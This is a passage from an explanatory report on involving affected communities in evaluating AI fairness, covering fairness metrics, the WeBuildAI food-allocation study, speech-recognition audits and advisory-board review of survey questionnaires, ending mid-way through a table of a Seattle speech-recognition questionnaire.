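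But being left out also harms people. Where people need speech software to reach a public service or a doctor, Cunningham and colleagues expect poor recognition to lead to denied access, delays and the tiring work of correcting errors. They also describe a vicious circle in which people who give up on a system supply fewer corrections and less data, so it gets even worse at understanding people like them. These harms are uneven. A Black user who can't type because of a disability may lose much more from a refusal than a neighbour who never uses dictation.

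Some marginalised communities want their data made public, so protecting them does not always mean keeping it private. StammerTalk, an initiative begun by speech researchers who stutter, collected recordings from other people who stutter, including conversations and voice commands. Community members pressed for the dataset to be public, and in a later survey both speakers and researchers reported feeling empowered. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* describes the project but adds that the core team designed it without the speakers.

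Refusal seems most powerful when a community has something developers can't get elsewhere, such as recordings of a language with few speakers. It is weaker for African American English, which has millions of speakers and appears in vast amounts of existing audio. If a Seattle board persuaded one university department to drop a project, a large company could continue similar work. The objection might still be worth making, because it would keep the department from contributing and put the board's reasons on record, but it probably wouldn't keep the police from getting better software.

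A community can set conditions on a project rather than refuse it or agree to everything. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) propose that communities help decide whether a system goes into use, how long it keeps data and when it should refuse to operate. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* proposes that contributors agree on permitted uses before recording anything, and decide which choices need the group's consensus and which belong to each speaker. It cites Databrary, an archive of videos of children, which admits only researchers who have had ethics training and whose institution has an ethics review board. Conditions like these can keep out careless users, but stopping a determined user requires someone with the power to enforce them.

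For some systems, the decision about whether to use them should come before any measurement of accuracy. Cunningham's example is facial recognition for policing in Detroit, where the city is the customer but residents live with the consequences. He would first try to find out whether the cameras make residents feel safer or more at risk from the police, and would leave open the option of not using them. Even a good comparison of error rates for Black and white faces would not show how the cameras affect residents' sense of safety.

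### Choosing a measure of fairness

If a project goes ahead, someone has to decide what would count as a fair result. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority. The difference disappears once the bank accounts for income, assets, education and credit history. But the minority has lower incomes and fewer assets because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. One observer may see no bias, because the algorithm predicts repayment accurately, while another may think it adds to racial inequality in wealth.

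Two common measures of fairness correspond roughly to those reactions. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, require the bank to make each of two mistakes, refusing someone who would have repaid and approving someone who would not, at the same rate in every group.

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply, and that the bank approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not:

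| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would not repay | 20 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 2 | 5 |
| Total approved | 74 | 50 |

The error rates are equal, since in both groups the bank wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay and wrongly approves 10% of those who would not. But it approves 74% of group A and only 50% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. To reach parity without refusing anyone it now approves, the bank must make 24 more loans to group B. Only five of the people it now refuses in that group would repay, so at least 19 of the new loans would go to people who would not. The bank would then wrongly approve at least 48% of the people in group B who would not repay, compared with 10% in group A, and the error rates would no longer be equal.

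As long as the groups repay at different rates, no lender can satisfy both measures unless it ignores repayment altogether, for instance by drawing lots. The mathematics doesn't determine which measure to give up. Someone who puts the wealth gap first might accept the unpaid loans in order to close it, while someone who has seen a relative lose a house to debt might not. People in group B could reasonably hold either view, and a community board would be a sensible place to find out why.

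Comparing error rates is the natural choice for speech recognition, because the software doesn't give transcripts to some speakers and deny them to others. If an employer used the transcripts to decide whom to interview, demographic parity would become relevant, and the evaluator would have to check the share of each group that got an interview as well as the accuracy of the transcripts.

Medical researchers have some experience with these measures. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, cites a 2024 project that substantially reduced racial gaps in predictions of opioid use disorder by adjusting an algorithm towards equalised odds. The review adds that such fairness evaluations are still uncommon. An adjustment like this can correct a gap, but people must first decide that the gap matters.

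For *Engaging an advisory board in discussions*, Brandt, Au and colleagues (2025) talked with a board about when a biased algorithm is ethically troubling. The four researchers also helped write *From Clinical Trials to Real-World Impact* (2025), which introduces software for detecting bias in how opioid studies define their outcomes and lists demographic parity among its keywords. The two kinds of work depend on each other, because gaps have to be calculated before a board can judge them, and software can calculate dozens that nobody would object to.

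A board and a statistician may also misunderstand each other's words. To a statistician, "bias" can mean any systematic error, such as a bathroom scale always reading a kilogram too high, while most people will hear an accusation of prejudice. A worked example like the loan table is probably a better start than a list of definitions, since members can say which outcome troubles them before they learn the term for it.

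An evaluator who chooses a measure without consulting the people affected may also solve the wrong problem. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a paper on letting people help write the rules of algorithms that affect them, gives an example from Boston. The city commissioned software to set school starting times, partly to reduce racial disparities. The public opposed the resulting plan and the city never adopted it, because its designers had overlooked other values and constraints that mattered to those affected.

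### Combining different views into one rule

Lee and colleagues spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers tell the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to choose convenient recipients, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but first it had to decide how to weigh need against driving distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would save petrol but send less food to poor neighbourhoods.

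The study began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Fifteen of the 23 completed all the individual sessions. The researchers paid them $10 an hour.

The researchers chose the factors that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews about fair allocation and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the type of food, the number of clients an organisation serves, the time since its last donation, the number of recent donations, and the poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in its area. They left out the type of organisation because people might use it to guess the race, sex or age of its clients.

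**Learning from choices.** Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one should get a donation. Software then estimated how much each factor mattered to that person, using a score of this form:

score = (weight 1 × travel time) + (weight 2 × poverty rate) + ... and so on for the other factors

If someone kept choosing poorer areas that were ten minutes further away, the poverty rate would get a large positive weight and travel time a small negative one. Since people aren't perfectly consistent, the method assumes that each judgment varies randomly around the score. A recipient with a much higher score is nearly always chosen, while two with similar scores are each chosen about half the time. The software looks for the weights that best fit the person's choices.

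**Writing the rules directly.** In a second session, 15 participants made their own points systems, for example giving more points for higher poverty, and tried them on a few pairs. This helped some of them settle their views. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing her rules that size should not matter. Afterwards, 13 participants judged another 50 to 100 pairs so that the software could update its estimates.

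Each person now had two models of their views, one estimated from their choices and one made of rules they had written. The researchers tested both on 50 new pairs and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person. They labelled the models "X" and "Y" to avoid favouring either method. Ten people chose the estimated model and five chose their own rules. The director of one recipient organisation chose his rules, which matched 76% of his answers, over the estimated model, which matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

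A staff member had the opposite experience. Her written rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it was closer to what mattered in practice. Neither model was a mistake, so her view of a fair allocation depended partly on how the researchers asked. A single survey question may therefore not reveal a community's idea of fairness.

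**Combining the rankings.** For each new donation, the software uses each person's model to rank all the possible recipients. It then combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for every position. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. In general, an option in position *k* out of *m* earns *m* − *k* points. Suppose that three people's models rank a food pantry, a shelter and a school club like this:

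| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Pantry | School club | Shelter |
| Recipient organisation | Shelter | Pantry | School club |
| Volunteer | Shelter | School club | Pantry |

The shelter gets 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 points, the pantry gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and the school club gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the shelter comes first. A Borda count uses the whole ranking, so an option that everyone finds acceptable can beat one that some people love and others put last. One staff member liked the method because it captured the subtleties of her thinking.

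The charity's stakeholders had unequal votes, however. All but one of the participants who discussed this thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. If the three voters in the example carry the weights 46, 24 and 19, the pantry gets (2 × 46) + (1 × 24) = 116 points, the shelter gets (2 × 24) + (2 × 19) = 86 and the school club gets 46 + 19 = 65. The pantry now wins, although two of the three voters put the shelter first.

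Each group's votes were divided equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient representatives had three. The participants' main reason for this was that staff understood the whole operation. A reader told only that "stakeholders voted" would probably not guess that one employee had as many votes as five recipient representatives. The people who ate the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

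The software shows the dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked recipients, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Most participants wanted a person to keep that role because a dispatcher may know things that aren't in the data.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018, and compared the results:

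| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = all organisations receive equally, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, donations were spread more evenly and went to poorer areas, and the typical drive was slightly shorter. Because no food was delivered, the simulation didn't test whether volunteers would have accepted the drives or whether organisations could have used the donations.

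It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from participation, because the study did not include an algorithm that engineers had designed alone. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, and almost any software that kept track of past donations could have corrected that. Choosing recipients at random, which produced a Gini index of 32, spread donations more equally than the participants' algorithm did, although it did not favour poorer areas.

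The evidence that people learned from each other is more direct. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but began to doubt it when she saw their models. Employees also found that they disagreed with each other about poverty, food access and the size of organisations. One volunteer saw that staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about. She still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less, which is a fairly good sign that the exercise gave participants real information.

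### Letting communities write the test

WeBuildAI used about eight factors that people could understand and put numbers on. The output of a chatbot or speech recogniser is harder to reduce to a few numbers, but communities can still define what counts as a good result. For *AI for Abolition*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which deal with harm through repair and social change instead of punishment. Six of the practitioners then joined a session where they checked the findings and imagined how technology might help them mediate a conflict.

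The team turned the practitioners' values into 12 questions for judging a language model's answers. One is whether an answer avoids words such as "punishment" and "should", and another is whether it accounts for cases where going to the police or a university office could make things worse. Annotators will compare pairs of answers, rate each answer against the values on a five-point scale and highlight the words that led to their rating. This test would penalise a chatbot for telling someone that they "need to" apologise, which an ordinary test of helpfulness probably would not.

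When Wang and colleagues wrote, they had designed the test but not yet reported any results. The project also began as an effort to build an AI system for the practitioners. The researchers asked early on what practitioners would be comfortable using technology for, which is better than assuming the answer, but a practitioner who wanted no AI would not have fit easily into the project.

For speech recognition, the plans are at an even earlier stage. In their 2026 article, Cunningham and colleagues propose a five-step audit but do not report having carried one out:

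1. Define where people will use the system, which language varieties they speak and how serious a failure would be.
2. Build a test set that includes everyday requests, specialist vocabulary, idioms, polite forms, switches between languages and cases in which the system ought to refuse.
3. Appoint fluent evaluators from each community, a technical evaluator and, where the stakes are high, a local expert in the field.
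4. Label the failures with a shared set of categories, which separate a wrong word from a changed meaning, a lost sign of respect or a reason for distrust.
5. Have the community evaluators settle disagreements, record their reasons and say what a repair would require.

The fourth step would catch failures that a word error rate misses. In Twi, a language of Ghana, one phrase about a person's mother can be a compliment, but a literal translation may sound like an insult. A system could transcribe every word correctly and still offend someone when the text is translated. In Yoruba, the same syllables can mean different things at a high, middle or low pitch, so the proposal would include a separate count of tone errors, with Yoruba speakers judging which ones change the meaning.

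The fifth step gives the final say to community evaluators instead of an outside majority, but they may disagree with each other as much as with the engineers. Written reasons would help others understand a decision, but the evaluators would still need a way to reach one, such as a Borda count or the 70% rule that some health boards use. The proposal also lets a small community start with a modest set of recordings, but sensibly requires larger samples, with margins of error, before anyone claims that a system is ready for use.

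*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* proposes involving the community even earlier, when a project decides what kind of speech to record. Conversations about queer life would realistically test how well software handles queer speakers, and might help explain why text filters flag queer language as toxic more often. But such conversations are intimate, and some people would decline to take part or later ask the project to delete much of what they had said. Reading prepared sentences aloud is safer but reveals much less about how people talk. Contributors would have good reason to choose between the two themselves, because all four authors list Meta's AI research lab as an affiliation, and a company that develops speech technology has its own interest in more realistic recordings.

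## How a board reviews a questionnaire

Researchers usually use questionnaires to learn about effects that error rates don't measure, and Liang and Wassink wrote theirs with feedback from the Seattle board. Checking whether other people understand the items (the questions or statements with their answer options) takes much longer than writing them, and many researchers seem to skip it. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that contained public surveys about AI, and 38 of them did not report testing their materials before collecting data. Some of those teams may have tested their questions without saying so.

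A board can help at every stage between the first idea and the final report, though some problems will be invisible to it:

| Stage | What a board can judge | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | Whether the researchers have missed a harm | How common the harm is |
| Writing and reviewing items | Unclear or insulting wording, missing answer options, demographic categories that don't fit | How many strangers will misread an item |
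| Cognitive interviews | Whom to interview, and what a puzzling answer might mean | Whether a few interviews have found every problem |
| Pilot | Whether the questionnaire is too long or too upsetting | Statistical reliability |
| Revision | Whether new wording fixes the complaint | How far new wording shifts the answers |
| Main survey and report back | Whom the recruitment will miss, and whether the researchers dealt with the board's comments | Sampling error |

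### Deciding what to measure

A board that sees a questionnaire early can change what it measures as well as its wording. In *Centering Reciprocity and Accountability in Community-Based Research*, Godderis and Root (2023) describe a survey of instructors at their Canadian university about what happens when a student tells an instructor about an experience of gender-based violence (a "disclosure"). They formed an advisory group of 12 instructors, including some on short contracts, and people from university offices and local sexual assault centres. Each member spent about six hours over two months attending two meetings and reading a draft.

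| Before the group's advice | After it |
|---|---|
| "What department do you teach in?" | A question about the instructor's primary teaching area, which may differ from the department |
| The researchers pictured a disclosure as a conversation | They also considered written, electronic, in-class, hallway, anonymous and third-party disclosures |
| No way to report an ambiguous disclosure | An "unsure/maybe" option |
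| One question on whether a student had ever disclosed violence | The same question, plus a table of nine kinds of violence and how often students had disclosed each |
| Nothing on the instructor's own attitudes | Agreement or disagreement that gender-based violence "is a significant problem on university campuses" |

The researchers made the first change after learning that part-time instructors often teach different subjects at several institutions, so a department may reveal little about their classes. The "unsure" option seems a clear improvement, because students sometimes only hint at what happened, and instructors would otherwise have to guess between yes and no. The attitude question let the researchers examine whether instructors who doubted the problem had different experiences of disclosure.

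Godderis and Root write that they would have abandoned the study if people who work with survivors had told them it would do more harm than good. Few advisory groups have that much influence, although nobody tested the promise. The group included no student survivors, because the survey was for instructors, and its members were unpaid. The researchers have doubts about both decisions. Their article gives good evidence that the group changed the survey, but they did not compare answers to the old and new versions, so only argument supports the claim that the data improved.

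### Reviewing the wording

Suppose that researchers want to compare how often voice assistants fail for Black and white users. They draft this item:

> How often do you have trouble getting your voice assistant to understand your accent?
>
> Never / Sometimes / Often / Always

Six experts see nothing wrong with it. A board of eight has several comments:

- "Your accent" makes the speaker the problem. Some people would feel insulted, and others would answer "never" because they don't think they have an accent.
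- A person who gave up on voice assistants after constant errors has no suitable answer except "never".
- It isn't clear which devices count, or over what period.
- One member wants to add "because you are Black".
- Another wants a separate question for each device.

The researchers accept the first three comments and write a new version:

> In the past 30 days, when you spoke to a voice assistant on a phone, smart speaker or car, how often did it get your words wrong?
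>
> Never / Some of the time / About half the time / Most of the time / Every time / I did not use one in the past 30 days

Anyone who picks the last option goes on to a question about why, with errors as one of several possible reasons.

The comment about people who gave up could change the survey's main result. Suppose that among 100 Black respondents, 40 use an assistant and often have trouble, while 20 have stopped using one because of errors. Among 100 white respondents, the numbers are 30 and 5. If everyone who stopped answers "never", the draft survey would record frequent trouble for 40% of Black respondents and 30% of white respondents, a gap of 10 percentage points. Counting the people who stopped raises the figures to 60% and 35%, a gap of 25 points.

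The researchers reject the wording "because you are Black". Respondents can notice a mistake but usually can't see its cause, and the survey is meant to test for a racial difference by comparing the two groups' answers. The researchers add an open question about what people think caused the errors. They also decline to repeat the item for each device, because that would make the questionnaire too long.

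### Putting a number on approval

Researchers often collect ratings as well as comments. The content validity index is the share of reviewers who rate an item as relevant to what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Each reviewer uses a four-point scale, from 1 for "not relevant" to 4 for "highly relevant", and the researchers calculate:

content validity index = reviewers who rate the item 3 or 4 / all reviewers

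Suppose that all six experts gave the draft about accents a 3 or 4, but only four of the eight board members did:

| | Rated it 3 or 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Board members | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Everyone pooled | 10 of 14 | 0.71 |

The pooled figure doesn't show that the two groups disagree. An item approved by four of the experts and six of the board members would also score 0.71, but both groups would then have mild doubts. The pooled figure also depends on how many experts and board members the researchers invite. With 12 approving experts instead of six, it would rise to 16 out of 20, or 0.80, even if no board member changed their mind. Researchers should therefore report the two groups separately.

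That rise would matter because a common pass mark is 0.78, which *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) recommends for panels of three or more experts. *Psychometric evaluation and adaptability of the simplified Chinese version of HOOS-12*, on a questionnaire for hip patients, cites a stricter rule that a panel of five must be unanimous. *Development and validation of the Individual Potentials Questionnaire (IP-Q)* uses 0.83 for a panel of six, which is the same standard as 0.78 in practice because five approvals give 0.83 and four give 0.67.

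The index also doesn't account for chance. If three reviewers tossed coins instead of reading the item, all three would approve it one time in eight. With six reviewers, all would approve it only one time in 64. The 2007 article converts the index into a modified kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The board's 0.50 is what coin tosses would give on average, but the four members who disapproved may all have the same good reason, so the researchers still have to ask them.

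*The content validity index* (2006) points out that researchers calculate an index for a whole questionnaire in two ways. They take either the share of items that every reviewer approved or the average of the items' separate scores. If six experts review ten items, approve five unanimously and approve the other five by five votes to one, the first method gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.92. A published figure therefore means little unless the researchers say which method they used.

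*The Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Healthy Eating Questionnaire* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports separate ratings of 48 items by eight experts and 16 lay people in Hong Kong, who judged each item's importance, relevance and clarity. An item passed with the experts if at least seven of the eight called it essential, and with the lay people if at least half did. Despite the lower threshold, 18 items failed with the lay people and five with the experts. Six of the eight experts also co-wrote the article, which may have made them more lenient.

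Of the 18 items that fell short in the lay people's scores, Liu and colleagues removed three, reworded 11 and kept four that they considered theoretically important. They also kept an item about vegetables and healthy skin, which the experts had scored low, because research supported the claim. These choices are defensible, but they show that separate scores protect a community's view only if researchers take low scores seriously.

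### Cognitive interviews

Board members who have spent a meeting discussing an item can no longer read it as a stranger would. Researchers therefore test it on other people in cognitive interviews, in which a person explains how they understood an item and arrived at an answer. Some interviewers ask people to think aloud while reading, as in *Community-Engaged Development of Strengths-Based Nutrition Measures*, a paper on scales for Native Americans living in cities. Others ask for explanations only after the person has finished the whole questionnaire. This is closer to how people will take the real survey, but by then they may have forgotten what they were thinking.

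In *Use of Cognitive Interviews in the Development of a Survey*, Hiratsuka, Beans and colleagues (2024) used the second method with 52 American Indian and Alaska Native adults. Their draft survey had 131 items on genetics and on the use of blood and tissue in research. The interviewers, also American Indian or Alaska Native, went back over some of the items with each person. They asked what the person thought of each item, what it meant to them, whether it was hard to answer and whether it was "offensive or insensitive in any way". Anyone who found an item difficult or offensive could then explain the problem or suggest better wording.

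One item asked about the risk of passing on "a predisposition to a disease" to one's children. All but one of the people interviewed about it asked what "predisposition" meant, yet they had answered "strongly agree". At most nine people discussed any one item, but the pattern is worrying because those answers would have looked like firm opinions in the survey data. The team changed the wording to "passing on a disease", which is easier to understand but slightly changes the meaning, since a child can inherit a raised risk without becoming ill.

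After the interviews, the researchers presented the results to each of the three communities and then to an expert panel. Leaders from the communities and the research centre chose the final wording of the 52 remaining items. The team dropped some items about spiritual beliefs because people did not know terms such as "biobank" and "cell lines". Shortening the survey made sense, but cutting an item for its vocabulary can remove a concern the community wanted to raise. A board can ask for plainer wording instead.

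The work is slow. Interviews lasted up to two and a half hours, and *Power Sharing, Capacity Building, and Evolving Roles in ELSI* reports that the process took longer than planned because staff needed training and one site recruited late.

A protocol for studying social contact, *Comprehensive profiling of social mixing patterns in resource poor countries*, lists the problems to look for. People may not know a word or be unsure what it covers. They may have the wrong period in mind, misread the logic of a sentence or struggle with a calculation. In the invented survey, an interviewee answers "never" to the revised item and then explains that her phone "gets there in the end", usually on the third try. She was thinking only of the final result. The researchers meant to ask about every mistake, so they change the end of the question to "how often did it get your words wrong the first time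 you said them?"

A handful of interviews can easily miss a problem. If one person in ten misreads an item, there is a 35% chance that none of ten interviewees will misread it. With twenty interviewees, the chance falls to 12%.

### The pilot

A pilot is a small trial of the whole questionnaire. It lets researchers see how long the questionnaire takes, where people give up and whether nearly everyone picks the same answer to a question. They can also start to check whether the questionnaire gives consistent results (its reliability), which nobody can judge just by reading it.

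Liu and colleagues tested their remaining 44 items on 120 people. They used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to items on the same scale rise and fall together, and treated 0.7 as the minimum. The attitude items scored 0.84 and the items on eating habits 0.81, but the knowledge items scored only 0.54. When 60 of the participants answered again two weeks later, their knowledge scores were also the least stable. One knowledge item, on recommended salt intake, had passed review by experts and lay people but was slightly negatively correlated with the rest of its scale.

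A board's review also can't reduce sampling error. If 40% of 100 respondents report frequent mistakes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Reducing it to five takes 400 respondents, however good the wording is. But a board can spot groups that the recruitment method will miss. Its members may know, for instance, that an online advertisement won't reach many older residents, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same gap.

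Boards are also well placed to notice when a questionnaire is too long. Escoto, Lomeli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating community perspectives to improve survey completion rates in public health research*, studied a COVID-19 testing project in San Diego whose survey had 198 items and took 25 to 30 minutes. The 9,147 people invited to complete it answered later questions less often. A question's position explained only about a fifth of the variation in how often the core questions were answered, so fatigue was probably not the only reason people skipped them.

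### Demographic questions

Evaluating fairness requires knowing which groups respondents belong to, and a badly chosen list of categories can offend people or hide differences between groups. In 2025, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, academics and civil society groups, finished its *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, written by McCullough and Villeneuve. They advise organisations to let people describe themselves, or at least choose more than one identity, and to collect only the information the assessment needs. They are wary of using software to guess race from a name or photograph, although it is cheaper and can produce a larger sample.

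Under Partnership on AI's demographic data guidelines, communities should at minimum be able to advise on how an organisation collects the data, for instance through an advisory group. Better practice is for them to help design the whole assessment, including the choice of demographic information. *Creating Equitable AI Systems with the Participatory & Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* reports that public comments on a 2024 draft led to more emphasis on overlapping identities and to the addition of age. The programme behind the guidelines has since ended. The guidelines suit fixed systems better than ones that keep learning after release, so an evaluator of a frequently retrained voice assistant would have to adapt them.

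More precise categories mean smaller groups. In a survey about a speech recogniser, a board in Seattle might object that "Black" combines people whose families have lived in the United States for centuries with recent immigrants from Somalia or Ethiopia, whose English may sound quite different. That is a good reason to ask for more detail, but dividing 60 Black respondents into four groups of 15 would increase the margin of error for a percentage near 50% from about 13 points to 25. Researchers can collect the detailed answers and agree with the board in advance on when to combine groups. McCullough and Villeneuve also suggest interviews or focus groups for people whose group is too small to analyse without threatening their privacy.

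These questions are also hard to place. In their survey on AI, Tahaei and colleagues put them near the end, so that thinking about a stereotype would not affect the other answers. But questions near the end may get fewer replies, and in San Diego the questions on race and sexual orientation got fewer than their position alone would predict. Interviewees called the one on sexual orientation uncomfortable and confusing. The evaluator needs these answers to compare groups. A board can help choose less useful items to cut, so that the demographic questions can stay at the end without coming so late.

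### Reporting back

Board members usually can't tell from a finished questionnaire which of their comments made a difference. A change log lists each comment, what the researchers changed in response and why they rejected any part of it. The entry for the voice assistant item might look like this:

| Comment | Decision | Change or reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your accent" blames the speaker | Accepted | Replaced with "how often did it get your words wrong" |
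| No answer for people who gave up | Accepted | Added "I did not use one in the past 30 days" and a question about why |
| Devices and period unclear | Accepted | Named three kinds of device and a 30-day period |
| Add "because you are Black" | Rejected | Respondents can't usually see the cause; added an open question about it |
| Ask about each device separately | Rejected | Would make the questionnaire too long |
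| An interviewee counted only final failures | Accepted | Added "the first time you said them" |

A team at King's College London kept a real log of this kind for a study that used group discussions instead of a questionnaire (Le Cunff, Logan and colleagues, 2023, *Co-Design for Participatory Neurodiversity Research*). The team planned to ask students about the mental effort of learning online. Its board had seven students with conditions such as autism, dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Members had a week to send first comments on the study plan, the information sheet and the consent form.

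The two dyslexic members noticed formatting problems that the researchers had missed. The team shortened the information sheet, used one font throughout and turned it into a web page so that readers could adjust the text. The team also clarified the definition of mental effort, the risks of taking part and the rules on who could join. When members asked for other formats, the team agreed to record a short video but kept the written sheet, because ethical guidelines required participants to read and consent to it.

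Members also wanted the sheet to include a section on adjustments for disabled participants. The team declined, to keep the sheet short, and planned to explain the adjustments at the start of each discussion. After the ethics committee approved the study, the researchers sent the board a "transparency report" explaining what they had done with each comment and why. In response to the board's final comments, they created a web page listing the adjustments, such as breaks and written copies of the questions, which students could read before deciding whether to take part. This is a good reason to send a log while there is still time to make changes.

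Researchers write the log themselves, so they can make a small edit sound like a large one. In the published King's table, for example, Le Cunff and colleagues report that they "clarified" a definition but don't give the old and new wording. The exact wording would let members judge how much had changed. The team also asked members about the process, and some said they had been unsure what was expected of them or when. The team had kept members anonymous to one another to help them speak freely, but three members wanted group sessions for anyone willing to give up their anonymity. The team promised regular online meetings.

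### Leading questions and broken comparisons

People often join a board because they have experienced the harm under study, and they may favour wording that prompts respondents to acknowledge it. The Canadian group's attitude question has this weakness. It asks whether people agree that violence is "a significant problem", and because some people tend to agree with any statement they read, the answers may overstate their concern. A more neutral version would be "How much of a problem, if any, is gender-based violence on university campuses?", with answers from "not a problem" to "a very serious problem". Researchers also write leading questions, such as the one in the invented draft that assumed the respondent had an accent.

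The list of nine kinds of violence is a harder case because it probably helps instructors remember disclosures they would not have thought to count, but may also draw attention away from kinds that aren't on it. Putting the general question first would at least keep the list from influencing answers to that question.

New wording can also make results harder to compare with earlier surveys. The San Diego project used standard questions from a US National Institutes of Health programme that aimed to combine data from many studies. Sixty-nine teams of researchers and community partners had helped to select and refine those questions, but the local board and participants still doubted that some were relevant. Escoto and colleagues tested 94 items for the next survey on ten earlier participants, who flagged 20 as confusing, uncomfortable or not applicable. The five Spanish speakers flagged 14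 and the five English speakers nine, with some overlap. The team removed seven items and reworded others after the national programme had reviewed the proposed changes. Responses to those items may no longer be strictly comparable with those from studies that keep the old wording.

If there is room, researchers can keep the old item and add the community's version after it. Otherwise, they can give each version to a random half of the respondents. Suppose 30% of the 200 people who get an old item about voice assistants report frequent errors, compared with 42% of the 200 who get the new one. The new wording then raises the reported rate by about 12 points, with a margin of error of nine points either way, and researchers can allow for that when they compare the new results with older surveys.

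A fairness evaluation needs a more demanding check, because the new wording may affect Black and white respondents differently, which would change the gap between them. With 100 people of each race answering each version, the margin of error for that change would be about 19 points, so the check could detect only a very large effect. The researchers would need a much larger sample, or would have to start a new series and say so. Starting again often sacrifices little in surveys about AI, since only one of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed reported several rounds of the same survey.

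## A questionnaire on speech recognition reviewed by a Seattle board

Alicia Beckford Wassink, a sociolinguist at the University of Washington, had counted speech recognition errors before asking people how the errors affected them. In 2022 Wassink compared four varieties of English from the Pacific Northwest and found the fewest errors for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano English. The next project, SocioLinx, went to the speakers themselves. Liang and Wassink published its results in June 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Liang (2026), in *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, a dissertation with a chapter on the same study, explains that Wassink conceived and designed it and was responsible for the fieldwork, while Liang did most of the writing. (This is Siyu Liang, a linguist, not the Calvin Liang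 who formed a board of transgender young people.)

### From first draft to the board

Wassink drafted the questions, and a user-experience researcher on the team who had worked with CBPR before helped revise them. The team then took the questionnaire to the Seattle board. Liang and Wassink write that they incorporated the board's feedback on the wording, the overall content, the questionnaire's impact, and how well the project fitted the board's own goal of making technology fairer locally.

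Most people who review a questionnaire take the study for granted, so asking about the board's own goals is unusual. A board that asks whether a project serves its goals can decide that it doesn't. Liang and Wassink don't mention whether any member had doubts.

This is the board that Cunningham set up at the University of Washington. The paper's acknowledgements thank the board's members and the students in his working group. Cunningham had close ties to the study. According to his CV, he worked in Wassink's laboratory from 2021 to 2024, Wassink sat on his doctoral committee, and the two were writing an article about African American users' experiences with voice technologies. Slides from the UW Sociolinguistics Lab, *SocioLinx Customer Discovery in Atlanta* (2024), credit him as one of the project's researchers.

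He may well be the unnamed user-experience researcher. If so, he helped revise the questionnaire and ran the meetings of the board that reviewed it, so a member who objected to the questions would have been criticising his work in front of him. The connection also helped, because without it the board would probably never have seen the questionnaire.

If the board gave each of its eight topics one session, it had at most two hours to review a questionnaire with 21 numbered questions, several with multiple parts. Liang and Wassink don't report how many members reviewed it or how long they spent.

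Liang and Wassink mention CBPR only when describing the user-experience researcher's background, where they cite an article by Harrington and colleagues about design workshops, not questionnaires. The board's role was closer to advising than to CBPR. Its members commented on questions that researchers had already written, and there is no sign that they collected or analysed answers or helped write the paper.

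### The questions

The paper's appendix contains the whole questionnaire, which is more than many survey papers provide. It begins with the respondent's speech and background and moves on to devices, experiences, ways of coping, feelings and willingness to help. These items matter most for the results:

| Item | What it asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How would you describe the way that you speak?" | Open |
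| 11 | The respondent's most memorable experience with voice recognition | Open |
| 13 | A time when a system had trouble with the respondent's "way of speaking" | Open |
| 14 | Which reasons describe the challenges | A list that includes "Voice technologies don't seem to take into consideration my cultural/ethnic/racial background" |
| 15a | What the respondent does about the challenges | A list that includes "Repeat what I said" and "I just stop using it" |
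| 16 | How it feels when a voice assistant doesn't understand or makes frequent mistakes | Open |
| 17 | How often the respondent expects the technology to understand their dialect or accent | Five choices from "always" to "never" |
| 18a | Whether the respondent would provide "voice samples or feedback" | Yes, maybe or no |
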